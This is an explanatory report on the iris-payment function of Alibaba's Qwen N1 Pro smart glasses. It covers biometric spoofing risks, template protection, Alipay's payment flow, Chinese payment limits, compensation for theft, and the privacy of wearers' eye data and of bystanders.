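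These checks don't protect an owner under threat, because the eye is genuine and the owner will look wherever the attacker demands. A PIN has a similar weakness, although its owner can at least pretend to have forgotten it. Spending limits, a delay on large payments, or a secret signal that appears to approve a payment while alerting the provider would all reduce the harm, and they work in the payment account rather than the camera.

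The launch reports document one hardware safeguard, chip-level biometric security from Qualcomm, which 智东西 says the iris check uses. Such security generally means that the processor can store keys and compare templates in a protected area that ordinary apps can't reach. This would make it much harder for malicious software on the glasses to steal a template or change a rejection into an acceptance. It would also protect against injected data if the eye camera sends its images directly to that area, but 智东西 mentions the Qualcomm feature in a single clause and doesn't describe the connection. The protected area can't detect whether an owner is being coerced, and detecting a fake eye still depends on the liveness software.

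### If a template leaks

A leaked password can be changed, but a person has only two irises, and their texture stays much the same for life, so a leaked template could remain useful to a thief for decades. It could also be useful against other services that use the same kind of code for the same eye. An attacker who knows how the software works may be able to construct an image from the template that produces a similar code.

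Websites usually protect passwords by storing a scrambled version, called a hash, from which nobody can easily recover the original. This works because the owner types exactly the same password every time. Two pictures of the same iris never give exactly the same code, and changing even one bit of the code changes the whole hash. The system therefore couldn't tell how similar two codes are by comparing their hashes.

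Protected templates get around this by scrambling the codes so that similar ones stay similar. A simple method flips each bit of the code where a secret random key has a 1. The table shows the result of applying the key 10110010 to the eight-bit codes from the earlier matching example, after the software has lined them up.

| | Original | After applying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 11000100 | 01110110 |
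| New code | 11011100 | 01101110 |
| Differences | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Scrambling two codes with the same key doesn't change the number of differences between them, so matching works as before. If a scrambled template leaks, the company can replace it with one made with a new key, and services that use different keys can't link their records of the same person. But anyone who steals both the template and its key can undo the scrambling, so the key should be stored separately, ideally in the protected area of the chip. This method only works for codes made of bits, so a neural network's lists of numbers need a different transformation.

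Ant International said its 2025 system had a "unique personal encryption key scheme" to protect user data. This might mean something similar, or it might mean ordinary encryption, which protects a stored template but usually requires the system to decrypt it for each comparison. The release doesn't explain the scheme, and the N1 Pro may not use it.

A new key doesn't stop a thief who copied the iris from a photograph. The glasses would apply the new key to both the copy and the owner's eye, so the two would still match. Engling argued in 2017 that iris recognition was riskier than fingerprints because people show their irises all the time. Since nobody can keep an iris secret, the glasses have to detect copies.

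## Completing a payment with the glasses

The wearer of the N1 Pro starts a payment, looks at the shop's code, checks the payment details and nods. If the iris check succeeds, Alipay pays the shop. The launch release doesn't explain how someone wearing glasses without a display learns the amount. Alipay's guides for other glasses suggest that a voice reads it out or that the wearer has to say it.

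### From linking to receipt

The N1 Pro uses an Alipay (支付宝) service called 看一下支付, roughly "look to pay", which is older than the iris check. Two guides explain how such payments work, but they cover only glasses that recognise their owner by voice. Alipay wrote one for companies that make glasses, and Alipay+, Ant International's cross-border payment network, wrote the other for its GlassPay system. The table uses these guides to fill the gaps in the release.

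| Step | What happens | Basis for the N1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Link the account | The owner connects the glasses to Alipay through a phone app | inferred from both guides |
| Register the iris | The owner puts on the glasses and the eye camera takes pictures | inferred from voice registration |
| Start a payment | The wearer speaks a command or presses a button | step documented, method inferred |
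| Look at the code | The outward camera reads the shop's code | documented, but not for payment terminals |
| Learn the amount | The glasses read it out, or the wearer says it | checking the details documented, method inferred |
| Confirm | The wearer nods | documented |
| Verify the iris | The glasses check that the wearer is the owner | documented |
| Send the order | Alipay's servers receive the order and move the money | inferred from both guides |
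| Receive the result | The glasses announce success or failure | inferred from both guides |

To link GlassPay, the owner opens the glasses' phone app, which leads to the payment app, where they agree to the terms and prove their identity. They then put on the glasses and read a text aloud so the system can make a voiceprint, a template of their voice. Finally, they set a spending limit. Iris registration presumably replaces reading aloud with looking where the app directs for a few seconds. The identity check has to come first because a thief who could register their own eye on someone else's account would pass every later check.

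On voice-operated glasses, the wearer can start a payment by saying "scan to pay", or include the amount, as in "pay 10 yuan". GlassPay also accepts a button press. The glasses then look for a code with the outward camera, which also takes photographs. The eye camera can't see the code, but when a counter displays several, it could help by showing which one the wearer is looking at. Sina Tech may have meant this in September when it reported that eye tracking could follow checkout equipment in complex surroundings. The launch release mentions only codes, but Huawei's glasses also recognise the small terminals that Alipay customers normally tap with a phone, so the N1 Pro may too.

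Accounts differ on which gesture confirms a payment. 徐 (2026), who saw the glasses at the Yunqi conference, wrote in *视频｜聚焦云栖大会* that a blink at the checkout pays the bill. Three weeks later, the launch release in 紫牛新闻 described a nod. Either Alibaba changed the gesture or the reporter simplified it. A nod is the better choice because people blink involuntarily many times a minute. Alipay's guide lists a demonstration mode, so a payment shown at a trade fair may not move any money.

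The nod could make the iris harder to photograph. When people nod while looking at something, their eyes turn the other way to keep it in view. The glasses move with the head, so the eyes turn relative to the eye camera. In the headset study by Mi and colleagues, such changes of gaze raised rejection rates more than anything else. The N1 Pro would therefore do better to use pictures from just before or after the nod.

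### Hearing the amount and the payee

Whether the wearer has to speak depends on the shop's code. A code that a till creates for one sale can include the amount, which GlassPay users then only need to confirm. A printed code on a market stall usually identifies only the seller, so the system prompts the user to say the amount. If the system gets the amount wrong, the user can say the correct one.

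Neither method needs a display. GlassPay supports glasses without one, and Alipay's guide for glasses makers includes a function that sends text for the glasses to read aloud. The N1 Pro already speaks translations into the wearer's ear, so it could speak a price the same way.

RFID世界网 is therefore only partly right that iris payment works without talking. The iris check replaces the spoken proof of identity, so a wearer could pay silently at a supermarket by pressing a button, listening to the total and nodding. At the market stall, they would probably have to say the price or take out their phone, because the code doesn't include the amount.

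Spoken amounts are easy to mishear. In Mandarin, 14 is *shísì* and 40 is *sìshí*, which differ only in the order of two similar syllables. If the glasses repeat the amount before the nod, the wearer can catch the mistake. In a loud restaurant, the wearer may not hear the amount, and the iris check will not catch the mistake because it only verifies identity.

It's less clear how the wearer checks who will receive the money. The release mentions confirming "payment information", which could include the shop's name, but neither guide lists the name as something the wearer hears. This matters because a thief can stick their own code over a shop's. The wearer can test the glasses by paying a friend one yuan and listening for the friend's name. If the glasses read out only the amount, the wearer should wait for the shop to confirm the money has arrived.

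### Iris or voice

The same service works without an eye camera on Huawei's AI glasses, released in June 2026. According to 17173's *支付宝宣布华为AI眼镜支持看一下支付 3步搞定 承诺被盗即赔* (2026), an owner who has linked the glasses and recorded their voice can pay in three steps. They say "pay 10 yuan" or double-press a button, look at the code or terminal, and say "confirm payment" or double-press again.

| | Voiceprint | Iris |
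|---|---|---|
| Noise | can spoil the identity check and the amount | can spoil only the amount |
| Being overheard | bystanders hear the confirmation | silent if the code includes the amount |
| Confirming | a short phrase | a nod and a usable picture of the eye |
| Copying | recorded or cloned voice | printed or artificial eye |
| Extra parts | none, as the glasses already have microphones | eye camera and infrared lamp |

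Neither the launch release nor the two guides gives a payment time. Saying "confirm payment" or nodding takes about a second, so the iris check probably saves little time at that step. Finding the code, reading out the amount and waiting for the server take the same time in both systems. The iris check may be faster in a noisy shop, where a voice user might have to repeat the phrase, and slower in bright sun if the eye camera needs several tries. Timing ten payments of each kind at the same till, including failed ones, would show which is faster.

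Voice cloning is the strongest argument for using the iris. A cloning program learns the sound of a voice from a recording and can then produce sentences the person never said. A thief who had the glasses and a recording of the owner's voice could make the clone say "confirm payment". Asking the speaker to repeat random words would stop a simple recording, but not a clone that works quickly enough. Alipay+ says its voiceprint check is designed to prevent spoofing, but doesn't say how often the check accepts recordings or clones.

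Glasses can defend against cloned voices better than a phone can. RFID世界网 lists five microphones and a bone-conduction sensor among the N1's parts. The sensor picks up vibrations in the wearer's skull when they speak. A cloned voice played through a loudspeaker would reach the microphones but hardly shake the skull, so the glasses could reject a voice that the sensor didn't also detect. RFID世界网 mentions the sensor only for recording speech clearly, and it isn't known whether Alipay uses it for security.

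Huawei's glasses also allow silent payment without an iris check, because the wearer can double-press the button at both steps instead of speaking. Alipay told customers that the system verifies both the device and the person using it, with help from the login system in Huawei's HarmonyOS. It's unclear how button presses could verify a person. The system may rely on the owner having unlocked the linked phone earlier, in which case it confirms less about the current wearer than an iris check would.

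Users of the standard N1 can presumably also pay by voice, since 17173 listed Qwen in June as a brand whose glasses already supported look to pay. The extra 382 yuan for the Pro therefore buys another way to prove identity, along with eye tracking and health sensors. For someone who mostly shops in quiet places and doesn't mind speaking, the iris check alone is a weak reason to choose the Pro.

### The earlier iris version of GlassPay

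Ant International announced an iris check for GlassPay in November 2025 and called it a world first. It wrote in one place that GlassPay "will add" the check and in another that it had already done so. It reported a successful test on AlipayHK but didn't say which glasses it used, how many people took part or what the results were. Xiaomi and Meizu were its first partners for "various payment functionalities", but that doesn't necessarily mean either company had put an iris camera in a product. Guo Peng, who runs Meizu's glasses business, called iris payment a critical step towards glasses that blend into daily life.

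The Alipay+ product page for GlassPay lists the iris check alongside voiceprints, but the GlassPay guide describes only voiceprints, so it is unclear how widely the iris check is offered. The guide may be older than the product page, or the iris check may be available only to selected partners.

The company had claimed a first before, in June 2025, when Alipay+ (2025) announced the world's first payment system built into smart glasses after a payment with Meizu's StarV Snap through AlipayHK. Yet Alipay+ began the announcement by noting that Alipay had already introduced a payment system for glasses. Its marketing is also inconsistent. Alipay+'s *Smart meets style*, a regional version of the GlassPay page, repeats "world's first", but the main page now has "one of the first".

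In its launch release, Alibaba claims an industry first for health monitoring but not for iris payment on the N1 Pro. It calls the eye technology innovative.

There is little evidence of how many people pay this way. In a 2025 release, Ant International reported that Alipay+ connected 1.8 billion user accounts to 100 million merchants, but that figure includes everyone who could pay through the network, nearly all of them by phone. Neither that release nor Alibaba's a year later gave the number of payments made with glasses.

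### What GPASS does

GPASS connects wearable devices to Ant's services, so a glasses maker doesn't have to build its own payment system. Ant introduced it at the 2025 Bund Summit. In its first year, it added payment by looking or speaking, a health assistant, parking payment and bike sharing to glasses and earphones, according to 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜蚂蚁GPASS首次展示LingDevice OS 1.0，开放AI可穿戴设备可信服务能* (2026).

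Alipay's guide divides the work of a voice payment among three places.

| Place | What runs there |
|---|---|
| Glasses | an Alipay app that starts the payment and reads the code, and a module that connects it to the maker's system |
| Phone | an Alipay module in the maker's app, which links the account and passes on the wearer's speech |
| Ant's servers | speech understanding, security and identity checks |

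The phone handles much of the payment process. Alipay has adapted the same software for a robot dog from the map service Amap. The dog scans a code, and its user pays by voice. In that version, Alipay assigns the payment and identity logic to the phone module, and the dog needs little more than a code scanner. GlassPay also requires the phone to be connected and online, unless the glasses have their own internet connection. N1 Pro owners will therefore probably need to carry a phone, even if they rarely take it out to pay.

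An iris check changes this division because the glasses take the pictures. The N1 Pro could send those pictures for checking, or compare the iris on its own processor and send only the result. In the second case, the servers would need proof that the result came from genuine, unmodified glasses, because malicious software could otherwise report a false match. GPASS is meant to provide this kind of trusted connection, but the launch release gives no details of it.

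The guide describes some protection against impostor software. Each maker gives Alipay the digital signature of its app, a code that changes if anyone alters the app, and Alipay checks it before accepting requests. The maker also has to register the model of glasses, or the linking page won't open. In return, the maker must give Alipay's app default access to the camera, storage and secure settings on the glasses, so an owner has to trust Alipay's app as well as Qwen's.

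In July 2026 Ant showed LingDevice OS 1.0, an operating system for wearables that grew out of GPASS. It supports voiceprints, iris checks and gestures made with a ring. Ant demonstrated it on a sample pair of glasses with a colour display. On 11 September, the day after the covered N1 appeared at the Bund Summit, Ant announced that GPASS was becoming Lingying, an operating system and open platform for AI agents.

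钛媒体 reports that Lingying offers chip makers, device makers and developers a shared base for identity, payment and connecting devices to servers. It gives apps a standard way to use cameras and sensors, so a developer can write one app for several brands of glasses. It also isolates data on the device and keeps records of user authorisations that could help settle payment disputes. Zhou Zhifeng of Ant said the company would not make hardware itself. The October launch release still used the name GPASS, so it's unclear how much of Lingying the N1 Pro runs.

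### How much the glasses can spend

China's central bank ties daily spending limits to how a payment company verifies its customer. Its rules for online payments, in force since July 2016, recognise three kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a digital certificate; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Rules for code payments followed in April 2018 and set a lower limit for static codes, such as those printed on shop counters.

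| Verification | Daily limit in the rules |
|---|---|
| Two or more kinds, including a digital certificate or electronic signature | agreed between company and customer |
| Two or more kinds, without a certificate or signature | 5,000 yuan |
| Fewer than two kinds | 1,000 yuan |
| Any verification, with a static code | 500 yuan |

An iris is a physical trait, so a payment verified by iris alone would fall under the 1,000-yuan limit. The glasses could supply a second kind of evidence if they or the linked phone held a digital certificate that nobody could copy. Alipay says it verifies both the device and the person on Huawei's glasses, which suggests this combination. If the N1 Pro works the same way, Alipay could agree a higher limit with the owner, except for payments using static codes.

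The one-in-a-million figure doesn't affect the payment limit, because under the rules the limit depends on how many kinds of evidence are used, not on their error rates. A very accurate iris check alone would have a lower limit than a mediocre one combined with a certificate. The rules also have no "financial-grade" category, the term IT之家 uses for the N1 Pro's iris check.

Alipay can also set stricter limits for glasses. Its guide includes an error message telling wearers to pay by phone when a payment is over the limit, but the guide doesn't give the amount. GlassPay users choose their own daily limit when they link the glasses and can change it later. If Alipay offers N1 Pro owners the same choice, a daily limit of 200 yuan would cover coffee and lunch while keeping any loss to theft small. The central bank may also revise its amounts, so the limit to rely on is the one in the Alipay app.

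### Who pays for a theft

Alipay's promise to compensate users of Huawei's glasses for stolen payments may not cover the N1 Pro. It was part of the June announcement about Huawei's glasses, and the N1 Pro's launch release doesn't repeat it. 17173 reported the promise as 被盗即赔 ("compensation if stolen"), without giving a maximum payout, a deadline for claims or the evidence required. Alipay may well apply the same policy to all glasses that use look to pay, but a buyer should get written confirmation.

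Under the central bank's rules, a company that verifies a payment with fewer than two kinds of evidence must promise to cover the customer's losses in full. If Alipay relied on the iris alone, it would therefore have to compensate the owner for a stolen payment. If it combined the iris with a certificate, this guarantee wouldn't apply, and the owner would depend more on Alipay's own terms.

A claim could depend on what "stolen" means. A stranger who pays with a copied iris has clearly stolen the money, but a promise about theft might not cover an owner who nods at the wrong amount by mistake. A false match is harder to prove, because Alipay's records would show a successful iris check, just as they would for a payment by the owner. A log of where the glasses were and which phone they were using could then help the owner more than the iris result. Anyone who loses a pair should unlink it from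 the Alipay account at once, which GlassPay users can do from their phone.

### When a payment fails

Alipay's guide lists error messages for voice payments, and the N1 Pro probably shares most of them. The table includes these messages, along with failures that produce no error because the system is working as designed.

| Problem | Likely sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses read the wrong shop's code | unfamiliar payee, or the shop receives nothing | don't nod; start again closer to the right code |
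| Code belongs to another payment service | message asking for an Alipay code | ask the shop for its Alipay code |
| Damaged or badly lit code | scan times out | move closer or pay by phone |
| Wrong amount heard | glasses repeat a different price | say the right amount before confirming |
| Iris refused | perhaps only a general payment error | straighten the glasses, try again, then use the phone |
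| Connection lost before the order goes out | network error | reconnect and try again |
| Connection lost afterwards | message that the result is unknown | check with the shop before paying again |

An unknown result is the payment failure that can most easily lead to the wearer losing money. If the phone loses its signal after Alipay pays the shop but before the result comes back, the glasses can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened. A payment system can detect a duplicate order if both copies have the same number, but a wearer who starts again creates a new order and may pay twice. For this reason, the guide tells the wearer to ask the shop. The payment history in the Alipay app should also show whether the money has left the account.

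The guide has no separate message for a failed identity check, only general ones such as a payment error that sends the wearer to their phone. If the N1 Pro does the same, its owner won't know whether the glasses rejected their iris or the server was busy. They might blame the network when the real cause is a high false non-match rate, which Alibaba's accuracy claim leaves out.

Taking the glasses off also ends a payment. The guide instructs makers to send an exit command when this happens, which would stop a thief who snatches the glasses from completing a purchase already under way. The guide doesn't show whether the thief could start a new one. The software also checks with the maker's system whether someone is wearing the glasses. The guide's sample code always returns yes, presumably as a placeholder that each maker has to replace with a real sensor reading.

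### Payments an AI agent prepares

Under Qwen's rule, which DoNews reported from the launch, the glasses only prepare the options for important actions such as paying or sending a message, and the user always makes the final decision. A presenter also described proactive AI as carrying out a step in a task that the user had defined earlier. The two statements are consistent if the agent may choose a product or fill in an order by itself but must stop before paying.

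The rule will matter more as the assistant takes on more tasks. On the day the N1 went on sale, news emerged of an upcoming agent, Qwen Go, which is meant to handle refund claims, car maintenance, sports bookings and price comparisons. It can telephone businesses and, with the user's permission, work on other platforms, according to DoNews' *千问AI硬件新品开售，让Personal Agent走出聊天框*. Such an agent could book the wrong day or choose a more expensive seller, and a user wearing glasses without a display would not see any of the steps.

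A simple voice command can start an unwanted order. One of the phrases that 支付宝 recommends for ordering coffee means "recommend a nice drink", but someone who says it may want only a suggestion. The confirmation step should prevent an accidental purchase, provided the wearer realises that the glasses are waiting for approval.

An iris check can't prevent an unintended payment, because it establishes who is wearing the glasses, not whether they want to pay. The nod is the only evidence of intention, and people nod for many reasons. A customer might nod when the cashier offers a bag, while the glasses are waiting for approval to pay for something else. The owner would then pass the iris check and approve the payment by mistake. Alibaba could reduce this risk by accepting a nod only within a few seconds after the glasses read out the amount, and only while the wearer is looking at the payment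 code. An online order has no code to look at, so it would need a more deliberate signal.

The glasses should also read the payee and amount aloud from the order that Alipay is about to carry out. If the agent misunderstands a request and then describes the order in its own words, it may repeat the mistake and still sound correct. For a hotel booking with dates, fees and cancellation terms, even an accurate summary would be too long to check by ear, so the wearer would do better to approve it on the phone.

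## Handling eye data and the privacy of other people

A wearer who uses every function of the N1 Pro supplies an iris template, a record of their gaze, measurements of their body and pictures of their surroundings. Neither Qwen nor Ant seems to have published where they store the iris template or how a wearer can delete it. Chinese law gives the wearer considerable control over this data, but it gives less protection to people nearby, whom the glasses' cameras can capture all day without their consent.

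### Four kinds of data

Qwen has separate terms for some functions of its glasses, including phone calls (*语音通话功能使用说明*, 2026) and navigation (*导航功能使用说明*, 2026). Both apply to existing and later models, so they should cover the N1, but neither deals with irises, gaze or health. The table therefore relies mainly on launch coverage. Owners may see fuller terms in the app when they register an iris.

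| Data | What it can reveal | Where it goes, as far as known | Published way to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris template | who the person is | unclear; possibly the glasses, Ant's servers or both | none apparent |
| Gaze record | interests, attention, tiredness | calibration runs through the phone app; storage unclear | none apparent |
| Body measurements | fitness, stress, possible illness | health reports and the assistant's memory | none apparent |
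| Images of surroundings | other people, homes, documents | scene recognition on the glasses; photos may pass through phone and cloud | none apparent for cloud copies |

Storage location matters most for the iris template, because people can't replace a leaked iris. The chip-level security from Qualcomm that 智东西 mentions would suit a template kept on the glasses, but it doesn't rule out a copy on Ant's servers.

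Apple has published a short account of how its Vision Pro headset handles iris data. According to Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy*, the encrypted data never leaves the device, even as a backup, and only the headset's secure processor has the key. Apple's *Optic ID matching security* adds that the same processor receives the eye pictures and turns them into a template. Publishing this much hardly helps an attacker, so security is a poor reason for Qwen and Ant not to do the same. They should also say whether they keep the original eye pictures, since deleting a template wouldn't necessarily delete those.

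A gaze record contains only directions, so it reveals little until it is combined with a picture from the outward camera. Together they show which shoe, menu item or colleague the wearer looked at, and for how long. LeiTech reported in July that the glasses would also combine eye movement, blink rate and body data to detect eye strain. According to DoNews, calibration takes about a minute in the phone app and corrects for differences between people's eyes. The calibration settings therefore also contain some information about the wearer's eyes.

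A gaze record would take up little storage. Thirty readings a second for eight hours make 864,000 readings, which at four bytes each take up about 3.5 megabytes, less than many photographs. The launch coverage leaves out whether Qwen keeps the readings or discards each one after using it to answer a question. Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep more. 雷峰网 quotes Song Gang, the Qwen vice president, as saying that the same Qwen understands the same person whichever device they use, which requires pooling at least some information across devices.

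Body measurements are harder to delete completely because the assistant draws conclusions from them. 凤凰网科技's *千问发布AI智能体眼镜与耳机* (2026) reports that the measurements are used to produce personal health reports and form part of the assistant's memory. The health model also analyzes long-term trends and exercise habits if the user agrees, 智东西 reports. In an example from DoNews, a user asked which fruit to buy, and the assistant took into account a mouth ulcer from an earlier conversation. Deleting a heart-rate chart might therefore leave behind the assistant's conclusion that the owner sleeps badly, for example, so a proper delete function would have to remove both the measurements and the conclusions drawn from them.

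In the system that Qwen showed at the launch, the glasses compress the raw photograph, the phone improves and crops it, and the cloud can improve it further. 智东西 doesn't report how long the cloud copy is kept or whether a wearer can skip that step. According to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, Meta keeps pictures and videos in its cloud for 30 days before deleting them automatically, and users can turn cloud processing off. The summary of *MYVU 隐私政策* (2025), from Meizu's glasses maker 星纪魅族, gives the retention period only as the minimum time necessary. The policy also promises to keep data collected in China within the country, subject to legal exceptions.

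Qwen's terms are more specific about phone calls than about iris data. To let the wearer call someone by name, the company uploads the phone's contact list, stores an encrypted copy in the cloud and may fetch the list again each time the function starts. The owner can turn the function off and delete the list under the phone settings for the glasses. An equally clear way to delete the iris template would settle much of the uncertainty. The contact list also contains the names and numbers of people who never agreed to Qwen's terms.

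### What Chinese law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classifies biometric data as sensitive, along with medical, financial and location data. A company may handle sensitive data only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and protects the data strictly. It must explain why it needs the data and how handling the data could affect the person.

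The company also needs the owner's separate consent to the iris check, so a single tick box for all of the glasses' terms wouldn't be enough. If the owner later withdraws consent, the company must delete the iris data unless another law requires it to keep them. It can't respond by refusing services that don't need the data, so the owner should still be able to take photographs and measure their pulse.

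It is debatable whether the iris check meets the test of necessity, since wearers can already pay by voice through the same Alipay service. Ant can reply that voices are easier to copy and that voice checks work badly in noisy shops. This reply is stronger if iris payment is optional, as it appears to be, and if the glasses use the iris template only for payment.

Before handling sensitive data, a company must also carry out an impact assessment that examines whether its purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how the people concerned could be harmed, and whether its safeguards are proportionate to the risk. The company must keep the report for at least three years but doesn't have to publish it, so the absence of a public assessment for the N1 Pro isn't evidence of a breach.

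Because Qwen and Ant divide the work, another requirement applies. A company that shares personal data with another company for the recipient's own purposes must name the recipient, explain what the recipient will do with the data and obtain separate consent. This could matter because Alipay tells glasses makers that it plans to combine its underlying data and identity checks to offer more services on glasses, and consent to an iris payment wouldn't automatically cover those services.

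China's measures on facial recognition, which the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security put into force on 1 June 2025, probably don't cover the iris template. They define facial information as biometric information about facial features, and China's national standard on personal information lists irises separately from faces. It would be less clear whether the measures applied if the N1 Pro's software also used the shape of the eyelids or the skin around the eye to recognise its owner.

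The gap matters because the measures are more specific than the general law. They require companies to keep facial information on the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless another law provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent. A company that stores the faces of 100,000 people must also register with the authorities. If these rules covered irises, the template would stay on the device by default, and registration would alert regulators once the glasses became popular.

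### Standards for smart glasses

The most relevant development in 2026 is the work by Ant and the Taier laboratory on evaluation standards, which 钛媒体 reported in September. A useful standard would test whether Ant's Lingying platform isolates data on the device and tracks authorisations. A laboratory could record everything the glasses send during a payment and check it for eye images. It could also withdraw consent and check whether the template is deleted from the servers. 钛媒体 doesn't say whether the standards will include such tests. A standard that Ant helps to write would be more convincing if other companies and independent researchers took part. The launch coverage of the N1 doesn't mention any binding rule specific to smart glasses.

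An expert quoted in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (陈, 2026) recommends that buyers of AI glasses choose models that process data locally, have a single control for turning off the camera and microphones, and use strong encryption such as AES-256. For glasses with a payment function, the expert also suggests looking for certification under PCI DSS, a security standard for payment cards.

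The first two recommendations are the most useful for the N1. Encryption protects data from outsiders, but not from a company that holds the key. PCI DSS covers card data, so a certificate would not show that Ant handles iris data well. A missing certificate would also mean little, because an Alipay payment need not put a card number on the glasses.

### World's iris scans

The best-known dispute over collecting iris data from the public concerns World, called Worldcoin until October 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. Since July 2023, people in many countries have looked into a metal sphere called the Orb and received digital tokens. The Orb photographs their eyes and face and computes an iris code. To show that each account belongs to a different person, World compares every new code with those already registered.

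Regulators in several countries intervened.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 and May 2025 | the government suspended the scans; the High Court later ordered the deletion of the biometric data |
| Spain | March 2024 | the regulator ordered a halt of up to three months |
| Portugal | March 2024 | the regulator ordered a 90-day halt |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | the privacy commissioner ordered an end to iris and face scans |
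| South Korea | September 2024 | the regulator imposed fines of about 1.1 billion won |
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | the regulator ordered a proper deletion procedure and the erasure of some data |
| Brazil | January 2025 | the regulator banned payment for scans |

Besides the security of the codes, the regulators objected to how World collected and kept people's data. Hong Kong's commissioner found that 8,302 people there had let World scan their faces and irises. The commissioner considered the face pictures unnecessary because staff at the sites could see that visitors were human. World also planned to keep data for up to ten years to train its software, which the commissioner judged too long. The Spanish and Portuguese regulators had received complaints about scans of children and about people being unable to withdraw consent. Brazil's regulator worried that payment would sway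 people's decisions, especially if they needed the money.

World replied that the Orb deletes its pictures after sending them to the user's phone, and that since 2024 the company has split iris codes into pieces held by separate organisations, none of which can read a code alone. World therefore considers the remaining data anonymous. The Bavarian regulator still required a way to delete this data, and World appealed. Splitting the codes improves security, since a thief would have to break into several organisations. But the system can still recognise a returning iris in order to reject a second registration, so people have reason to want their entries removed.

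On 6 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned about a foreign company that had used crypto tokens to attract people around the world, scanned their irises and transferred the data. The ministry called this a threat to personal information and even national security. It didn't name the company, though the description fits World. Its post also warned about the misuse of faces and fingerprints. The warning isn't a judgement on iris payment by a Chinese company.

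World needs a central collection of iris codes to search for duplicates. The N1 Pro only has to verify one wearer, so the template can stay on the glasses. If World's codes and masks were the size used in Daugman's method, 512 bytes per eye in total, the data for both eyes of ten million people would take up about 10 gigabytes, and a thief could copy all of it onto one memory card. A thief who broke into one pair of glasses would get one person's template, about one kilobyte.

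This advantage depends on where Ant keeps the templates. One-to-one verification checks only one person per payment, so it doesn't require a large collection of templates, but Ant would still build one up if it stored them on its servers. A thief, an employee or an authority with a legal order could later search that collection to identify a stranger. Buyers would therefore learn more from a clear statement about storage than from Alibaba's description of the check as secure.

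### When sensing becomes recording

The N1 and N1 Pro sense their surroundings all day using greyscale frames. DoNews describes this as separate from recording, which uses a colour camera. The vision model that recognises scenes runs on the glasses themselves, according to 虎嗅's *阿里的秘密藏在40g里* (2026).

Qwen argues that sensing is not the same as recording. It also says that proactive functions need the wearer's permission and have to be switched on in the app. The glasses can read a train booking only if the wearer has linked their trips, and they start recording sound in a meeting only if the wearer has set up the note-taking task.

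The technical part of this argument is reasonable. A chip that discards each frame after recognising a station leaves much less data to steal than a camera that stores video. The low power figure also fits Qwen's description, because filming and uploading all day would quickly drain the battery.

Removing colour, however, does little for privacy. People easily recognise faces in black-and-white photographs, so the number of pixels matters more. DoNews doesn't give the resolution. If a frame were 320 pixels wide and covered 100 degrees, a face 16 centimetres wide would span about 29 pixels at one metre and 10 at three metres. Someone who knew the person might recognise them at one metre, but at three metres the face would be little more than a blur. With twice as many pixels across the frame, the same would be true at two and six metres.

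An owner can partly check whether the camera images stay on the glasses by leaving sensing on with no other task running, then looking at the phone's record of data used by the app. One uncompressed image of 320 by 240 pixels, with one byte per pixel, is 76,800 bytes. Sending one every second would use about 276 megabytes an hour, or perhaps 28 after compression, which should show up in the record. The test wouldn't detect a few images sent now and then.

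The boundary between sensing and recording is also less firm in use than in Qwen's description. If the wearer turns on the picture diary, the glasses automatically photograph moments such as breakfast, a cat or a sunset and upload the pictures to be turned into an illustrated album. A friend at breakfast may appear in the album as a cartoon, but the original photo will already have been uploaded.

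Meeting notes raise the same problem with sound. The glasses monitor sound for signs of a meeting, so the microphones are on before note-taking begins. Once it begins, the glasses record everyone in the room. The wearer may have set up the task weeks earlier and forgotten it, and the others may not know about it.

### People who did not agree

The wearer can't give permission on a bystander's behalf. Hurley (2025), in *AR glasses blur the lines of when it’s obvious a company is…*, reported a privacy expert's concern that people can no longer easily tell when a company is collecting their data. A website can show a notice to the person whose data it collects, but a passer-by gets no notice from someone else's glasses and can't get to the settings to refuse. Meta (2025) states that its own glasses continuously generate data about their use and environment, so the problem isn't unique to Qwen.

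Chinese law leaves this partly unresolved. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family purposes, which would cover most holiday photographs, but it doesn't exempt a company that receives those photographs. Collecting data counts as handling it even if nobody stores it, so Qwen's distinction doesn't by itself put sensing outside the law. However, if the images never leave the glasses and nobody in them is recognisable, Qwen can argue that it handles no personal data. The Civil Code separately protects people's private spaces and activities from being filmed, whatever the device.

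Eye tracking can bother people even when nothing is recorded. DoNews suggests that a colleague in a meeting may feel uneasy if the glasses detect that the wearer is looking at them. People don't normally expect a computer to be able to log who looks at whom in a meeting.

Makers usually rely on a small light to warn people that glasses are recording. In September 2021 the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the light on Facebook's first Ray-Ban glasses was noticeable enough, and said the companies hadn't shown them thorough field tests. The light can also be disabled. The technology site 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was doing this to Meta's glasses for about $60. Neither 智东西 nor DoNews mentions a recording light on the N1, so a buyer may want to check in a shop whether it has one, and whether it comes on for the picture diary and for sound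 recordings.

An indicator light would do little to alert people to continuous sensing. People would learn to ignore a light that stayed on all day, and one that came on only for photographs wouldn't show when the glasses were sensing. A visible shutter over the camera would be clearer, but closing it would disable the functions that Alibaba most wants to sell.

In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and other public databases, and could find the names and some personal details of strangers they met. Software outside the glasses identified the people, so any glasses that can send a clear photograph to a phone could be used similarly. The demonstration doesn't show how often people do this.

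China already bans smart glasses from its university entrance examination to prevent cheating, and offices or changing rooms may have their own rules. Early coverage of the N1, which had been on sale for only days, includes no count of complaints from bystanders. A wearer can avoid most disputes by turning off automatic meeting notes and asking before recording.

### Selling the glasses in the EU or Illinois

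In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. Qwen would normally need the owner's explicit consent for the iris check, and would almost certainly have to assess the risks beforehand. It would also need a legal basis for any pictures of bystanders that reach its servers, because the exemption for household activities covers the wearer but not the company. The Pro's mood estimates could also bring it under the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

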